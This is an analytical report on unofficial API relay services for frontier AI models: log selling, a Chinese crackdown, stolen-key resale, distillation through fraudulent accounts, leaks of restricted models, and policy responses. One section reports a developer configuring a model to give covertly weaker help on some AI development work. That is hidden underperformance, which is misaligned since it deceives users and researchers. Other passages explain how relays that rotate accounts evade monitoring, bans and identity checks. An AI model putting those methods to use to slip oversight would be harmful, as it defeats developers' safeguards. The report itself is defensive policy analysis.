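There is some evidence that relays sell their logs, but it is ambiguous. Datasets of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.6 circulate on Hugging Face with no clear source. They could have come from a relay's logs, but anyone with a Claude account could have produced them. Qian also argues that sellers need income from logs to charge only 5% or 10% of the official price. However, stolen accounts and substituted models could also make such prices possible, so a low price isn't evidence that a particular relay sells its logs. Relays could easily sell prompts, and it is plausible that some do, but the scale is unknown.

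### China's warning and police action

Most relays operate without the registration that Chinese law requires of AI services. Qian reports that small relays usually went unpunished and that larger ones faced a greater risk of punishment.

On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a warning about relays, which CCTV News' *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026) reproduces. The ministry said that some relays keep and sell users' data, pass off weak models as strong ones, or plant malicious code. It also said that some send data abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose state secrets. The warning gives no figures and names no relay.

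The ministry credited relays with filling a gap in the market and advised users to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from their prompts and change their keys regularly. It didn't tell people to stop using relays. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) presents the warning as being about foreign models, but the ministry's text also covers relays for Chinese models.

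Police had already acted against at least one operator. China Newsweek reported that in May a man in Shanghai who goes by Guapi announced that his relay was closing. He wrote that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models, that he was out on bail, and that he expected a conviction. He had handed over his proceeds and couldn't refund his customers' balances.

The legal risk seems to depend largely on how a relay gets its access. Shao said reverse-engineering a foreign company's login system to get around its protections could count as breaking into a computer system under Chinese criminal law. A relay operator told the magazine that his wholesalers would now deal only with businesses that had an internet licence. He was building a new platform with officially authorised models and expected to charge more.

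Police figures on enforcement against AI services don't count relays separately. CCTV News' *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (2026) reports that police carried out more than 600 inspections of AI services in the first half of the year, leading to over 30 warnings, correction orders, closures and similar measures. In August, The Epoch Times' *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) reported that several relays had stopped or reduced access to GPT and Claude, and that Hangzhou police had summoned an operator. The report of the summons is based on screenshots of a group chat, and there seems to be no stronger source.

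### Whether supply fell

People in the trade estimated that 60% to 70% of the relays they could find online had disappeared within three months of May, according to *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a column on the technology site TMTPost. The column calls this a rough estimate and notes that no official body has counted the closures.

Relays also often close without police action. The same column cites a security team that revisited a group of relays after six months and found that over 70% of their domains no longer opened. At a steady rate, that would mean about 45% closing in three months. The estimate for the summer is higher, but it is a guess and covers a different group of relays. Tech Planet describes a saturated market in which a price war had sharply reduced profits and small operators were leaving.

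A dead domain also doesn't always mean that a seller has left the business. TMTPost reports that many small relays last one to three months, take customers' money and reappear under a new name. Team Cymru's traffic records from late August show that Chinese customers were still using relays heavily, and in October The Information found resellers working openly enough in Beijing for a neighbour to count them. The crackdown probably reduced the number of visible sites in China for a while, but there is no good evidence that the total supply fell. Measuring the change in supply would require a scan from before May using Team Cymru's method, or a series of prices for the same relays through the summer.

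## Effects on safety controls that depend on controlling access

AI developers try to limit misuse partly by controlling who their customers are. They refuse to sell in some countries, ban accounts that break the rules, and reserve the riskiest versions of their models for people they have vetted. A relay lets a user reach the model through someone else's account, which defeats some but not all of these controls. When someone uses a modified open-weight model, the developer is not involved in the exchange.

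### Five controls in three channels

| Control | Relay to the real model | Relay serving a substitute | Modified open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional and identity checks | The developer checks the relay's account holder, not the user | The user never reaches the restricted model | None |
| Account monitoring and bans | The developer sees the prompts under the wrong name | Only the substitute's supplier can see the prompts | None |
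| Refusals and output filters | Both still work | The user gets the substitute's, which may be weaker | Whoever modifies or runs the model can remove both |
| Release to selected users | Fails if a selected user's account is in the pool | Holds | Holds, unless an open-weight model is nearly as capable |
| Withholding weights | Holds, though the answers can train another model | Holds | The developer has already given this up |

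Training builds refusals into a model's weights, and developers also run separate filters on their own servers to check prompts and answers. A relay's operator can't switch off either, so someone who asks Claude for help with a weapon through a relay faces the same refusals and filters as an official customer, though the relay makes them anonymous. Someone who downloads a model doesn't get the filters, and can choose a copy from which a volunteer has already removed the refusals.

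A relay that secretly serves a substitute model cheats the customer but also keeps them from using the advertised one. The risk of misuse then depends on the substitute. A customer who pays for Claude and receives a small uncensored model will get fewer refusals, but the model will also be less capable.

However, the filters vary by account. A relay with one verified account in its pool could sell anyone access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

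Relays also make it harder to notice a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. A developer can connect the requests if they come from one account, but a relay that rotates accounts spreads them across several and mixes them with other users' requests. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, makes the same point about mixed traffic, but it cites Anthropic, so it isn't independent evidence.

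### Criminal resale with stolen keys

The best-documented criminal case involves a seller working against the filters. CyberScoop reports that in December 2024 Microsoft asked a Virginia court to let it seize the infrastructure of ten unnamed people. Microsoft alleged that they had used stolen API keys to sell access to Azure OpenAI. It later named four developers, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft says members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, collected custom

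' credentials that had been left exposed in public sources. According to The Record, Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names.

According to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025), the group sold access to the accounts along with detailed instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft kept control of the models throughout, but the group's tools still got past the safeguards. A relay to the real model therefore leaves the filters in place, but customers may be able to bypass them, and a seller can make this easier by selling a working method along with the access.

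The account holders were genuine customers, so an identity check would have passed them, and monitoring would have pointed to them as the culprits. This account rests on Microsoft's allegations in a civil case. Microsoft kept the images and prompts out of its filings to stop them from spreading, so outsiders can't judge how often the method worked. The trade has continued since the lawsuit. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and exploit free-trial credits to resell access.

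### Distillation through relays

Other AI developers can misuse a model without asking for anything a filter would block. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed nearly four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1% to DeepSeek.

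Anthropic says the developers used commercial relays that spread requests across its API and other companies' clouds. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It is unclear how many of these accounts are included in the total of 24,000.

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer running several coding agents could send more than that in a day, so the number of requests from one account would be weak evidence of abuse. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as a prompt that told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt is harmless by itself, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

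The DeepSeek accounts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce examples for training another model to reason. In other prompts, they asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that its grades could serve as rewards in training. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected it. After Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

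In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on Claude, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

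| Company | Anthropic's count, February 2026 | The US agencies' account, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning and specialist data for R1 and V3, from late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reasoning and coding data for M2, in late 2025 |
| Alibaba | Not included | Coding and customer-service data for its models, in late 2025 |
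| StepFun | Not included | Coding and agent data for Step 4, from late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not included | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, by mid-2026 |

The agencies say the companies used relays as well as official APIs, cloud providers and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. Closing the relays would therefore not end distillation.

Anthropic's main safety argument is that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is probably true, but anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, however its developer trained it. Distillation adds to the risk by making models more capable. If it makes an open-weight model better at writing attack software, every uncensored copy of that model may improve too.

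In this dispute, "guardrails" can also refer to safeguards for political neutrality, which has little to do with whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Michael Kratsios warned in an April White House memo that distillation could strip away guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

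### The replies, and what outsiders can check

None of the six companies immediately answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded by urging the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears".

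According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry had replied in much the same way to an earlier accusation about Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated that reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, observes that the ministry both rejected the claim and defended the practice.

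Distillation is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI has sold tools for it. But the ministry's comparison doesn't address the accusation of fraudulent accounts and forbidden access, because an American company can download and use an open-weight Chinese model without a false identity.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic published none of the underlying records. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the disclosure to argue for export controls, so an independent examination of the logs would be valuable.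 The agencies may have relied partly on the same companies' records, in which case their agreement with Anthropic is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Some of the agencies' dates can't be right. They list 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 itself came out in January 2025, before even Claude 3.7, though the agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

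The claim about Kimi K3 could be true only within limits set by the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it from 12 June until about the end of the month, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had less than three weeks of public access to Fable 5. That is enough time to collect answers for the last stages of training, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests, but Fable 5 can't have been the source of most of K3's abilities.

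The counts don't show how much distillation helped, either. DeepSeek says it used about 800,000 examples to train the six small models it released with R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. An outsider could look for Claude's habits in the finished models, but a model can also pick those up from Claude's answers elsewhere on the internet, so a model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that its developer used fraudulent accounts.

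Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore incomplete whether or not DeepSeek distilled anyone's model.

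### Bans as a running cost

A large relay can replace accounts that are banned. If a network keeps 20,000 accounts open and each lasts 40 days on average, it has to open 500 new accounts a day. If better detection cuts the average to ten days, it has to open 2,000 a day. Bans therefore make a relay harder to run without necessarily stopping it, and developers can increase the difficulty by catching accounts sooner or by making each one harder to open.

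Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect distillation and coordinated accounts, and that it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. Sharing helps because a relay can spread its requests across several companies so that none of them sees the whole pattern. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. Fraudulent access through security research programmes is worrying because developers may give security researchers looser safeguards.

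The US agencies advise developers to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and new accounts that reach their limits immediately. Developers should be able to find many shared accounts this way. However, a programmer who has just bought a coding agent and uses it heavily would show the same signs, so a developer would need further evidence before banning anyone.

Developers can also look for relays from the user's side. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher found a hidden channel in Claude Code that encoded where a user's traffic was going. A marker like this could identify relay customers, since they have to set the program to use the relay's address. But users have good reason to object to secret features in a program that can read files and run commands.

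### Altered answers mislead researchers too

The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Anthropic had already tried something similar with Fable 5. It disclosed in the model's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with some advanced AI development work without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

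AI researchers and developers objected to the restriction within hours, and some called it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made it visible. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the affected requests, which it describes as suspected distillation, now go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It adds that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

Secret alteration would also undermine audits of resellers, which assume that the official model gives every account answers from the same distribution. If a developer weakened its answers to a relay's accounts, an auditor would find that the relay's answers differed from the official ones and might accuse the relay of substituting a model, even though it had forwarded every request faithfully. If the developer instead suspected the auditor's account, which might send the same prompts hundreds of times, and weakened the answers it received,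 the auditor's reference answers would be wrong.

Safety researchers could make a more dangerous mistake by underestimating what a model can do. If the developer alters its answers to users it suspects, a test of whether the model can help with cyberattacks might find it weak, while a user who avoided suspicion would get its full ability. The developer could exempt registered researchers, but they would then be testing a different service from the one other people use.

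Distillers may cope with altered answers better than researchers do. The agencies report that the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to test answers for countermeasures and that they switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks them. An academic with one account can usually do neither. An open refusal gives a distiller some information about the safeguard, but nobody will mistake it for the model's best answer.

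### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Restricted release avoids some of these problems by keeping most people out from the start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to more than 40 companies and institutions for defensive work (Tech Brew, 2026). But a small group on the chat service Discord got in the same day.

The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's usual naming pattern. The group had help from a member who worked for a contractor to Anthropic and from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, according to Fortune (2026). The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its article two weeks later, which suggests that monitoring had failed to detect the group, or at least hadn't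 led Anthropic to cut it off.

These reports all depend on Bloomberg, but the group gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. The reports describe private use by a few people, and none mentions a relay selling Mythos Preview.

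Access to a restricted release is more likely to leak as the number of trusted organisations grows. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a given month, five organisations would have about a 5% chance of at least one leak that month, and 40 would have about a 33% chance. The real figures are unknown. Contractors also add people whom the developer may not have vetted.

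The restriction still kept the public from using a model of this class for nine weeks, until Fable 5 came out with safeguards. During that time, programme members could look for flaws in their software. How much this helped depends on how quickly they fixed what they found. Another article in Fortune (2026) warns that AI can now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders may be left exposed.

### The limits of checking nationality

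Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed an identity requirement that was much harder to meet. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own employees.

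The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic turned the two models off for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had to do so to be sure of complying. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (Malwarebytes, 2026) attributes this to the near impossibility of verifying every user's nationality. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, and that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

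Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Even a developer with good controls would have to trust its business customers to check their own users, because a customer's software may pass on requests from thousands of people the developer has never met, much as a relay does.

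### Whether restrictions push people into riskier channels

A common objection to these controls is that they drive ordinary users to relays and fake sites while determined attackers get through anyway. Field tests of these unofficial channels found stolen credentials and malicious commands, and audits found wrong or badly configured models, which is good evidence that the channels are riskier for users. It is less clear how many people use them because of a restriction.

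The CISPA audit offers some support. Most of the researchers whose code called shadow APIs worked in places with restricted access and had ordinary reasons to want the models. But some sellers in the audit undercut the developers' prices, which may have attracted customers too.

BforeAI's *Fable, Claude, and Mythos Ban* (2026) counted 117 new domains that used the names of Anthropic's products between 1 May and 21 June, with a rise in the days just before and after the June suspension. The suspension came without warning, so it can't explain the registrations before it. Fable 5's launch three days before the suspension is an equally good explanation for the rise, as DeepSeek's fame was in 2025, so the suspension is a weak natural experiment. BforeAI sells protection against such domains, and it counted registrations rather than victims. Its count may also include unrelated domains, because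 "fable" is an ordinary word.

The suspension made substitution fraud easy to recognise. Anthropic had turned Fable 5 off for all customers, so a relay that still claimed to sell it in mid-June was almost certainly selling something else. A record of relays' catalogues and answers from those weeks would be useful evidence about substitution.

Some people use open-weight models instead. According to an article in Lawfare, a website about national security law, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The article argues that denying access may have sped up this shift by forcing China to build a cheaper alternative and give it away. But many OpenRouter customers could have bought GPT or Claude through the same account, so price and quality probably explain much of their choice.

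A programmer who leaves a relay for a documented host of an open-weight model, or runs a clean copy at home, is less exposed to theft, but the developer of the closed model can no longer see that person's requests. A restriction can therefore make some users safer while making misuse harder to monitor.

### What still deters misuse, and what delay is worth

Getting around a control still carries risks, even when the price per token is low. A criminal who uses a relay has to show its operator every prompt, and the operator may keep a copy, sell it or hand it to the police. A substituted model may give plausible but wrong instructions, which matters more in a long technical project than in a chat. The account may also close partway through. These risks don't stop a determined person, but they should discourage some opportunists.

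There is little direct evidence of how many people are deterred, because developers count the accounts they ban, but people who never try leave no record. The deterrent is weak against a well-funded company, which can test relays, buy from several at once and check the answers it gets.

Open-weight models come with almost none of these costs, so the value of restricting a closed model depends on how far ahead of them it is. According to WDEZ (2026), Moonshot said that Kimi K3's performance approached Fable's. K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Moonshot's comparison also held for dangerous abilities, withholding the weights would have delayed access to those abilities by a little over three months. The delay would have been longer if K3 was weaker at hacking than on general tests.

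A three-month delay can give software companies time to fix the flaws that the new model finds, and developers time to learn what misuse looks like before a copy appears that nobody can monitor. But the delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare and the eventual release is just as dangerous.

### Prosecution, wider access and stricter identity checks

One proposal is to prosecute resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues that Washington already has the tools to pursue them. The sellers it describes advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, so investigators should be able to find them easily. Prosecution could also reach people who profit from many accounts at once, whereas a ban removes only one account.

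Many sellers are in China, which makes them difficult for American authorities to pursue. The authorities could still act against suppliers, payment services and rented servers within their reach. Team Cymru found one cluster of 304 relays on rented American servers, and two of the people in Microsoft's case were in the United States. Prosecutors would probably have the strongest cases against sellers who use stolen keys or payment cards. A seller who pays for a subscription and breaks its terms may have done much less that a court would treat as a crime.

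Prosecution may also do little about distillation. According to an earlier Lawfare article, the White House's plan was unlikely to worry Chinese developers. The article noted that Google's disclosure involved 100,000 queries, a small number for a company that can open its own accounts.

Supporters of wider official access would instead reduce demand for relays. Uren argues that students, developers and hobbyists help finance the relays that distillers also use. If those customers could buy access officially, relays would lose income and distillers would have less ordinary traffic to hide in. For example, if distillers made up 5% of a relay's traffic and four fifths of the rest moved to official accounts, the distillers' share would rise to about 21%, which should make distillation easier to spot.

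Wider official access would bring ordinary users under the developer's own monitoring, and they would no longer have to trust an unknown relay operator with their prompts. But distillers would have more legitimate-looking accounts to hide among, and some users would still choose relays for the discount. A developer could open access to older or less capable models first, since misusing them would do less harm and open-weight rivals are already available.

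Stricter identity checks would raise the cost of each account, which would most hurt sellers who rely on free credit. At the deepest discounts, such a seller can spend only about nine US cents on an account, far less than a convincing identity is likely to cost. Shared subscriptions are harder to stop this way. If an identity cost $30, it would add only 15% to the first month's cost of a $200 plan. The checks would be more effective if combined with quick bans, because the seller would then have to buy a new identity and a new plan after each ban.

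Identity checks also harm some people. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes identity brokers who create false credentials and parts of the trade that exploit people who supply biometric data. Stricter checks would raise the price of this data and might draw more poor people into selling it. Honest customers without acceptable documents could lose access, and some might turn to the same brokers. Limiting strict checks to models' most dangerous abilities would reduce these harms and the number of people developers must vet thoroughly.
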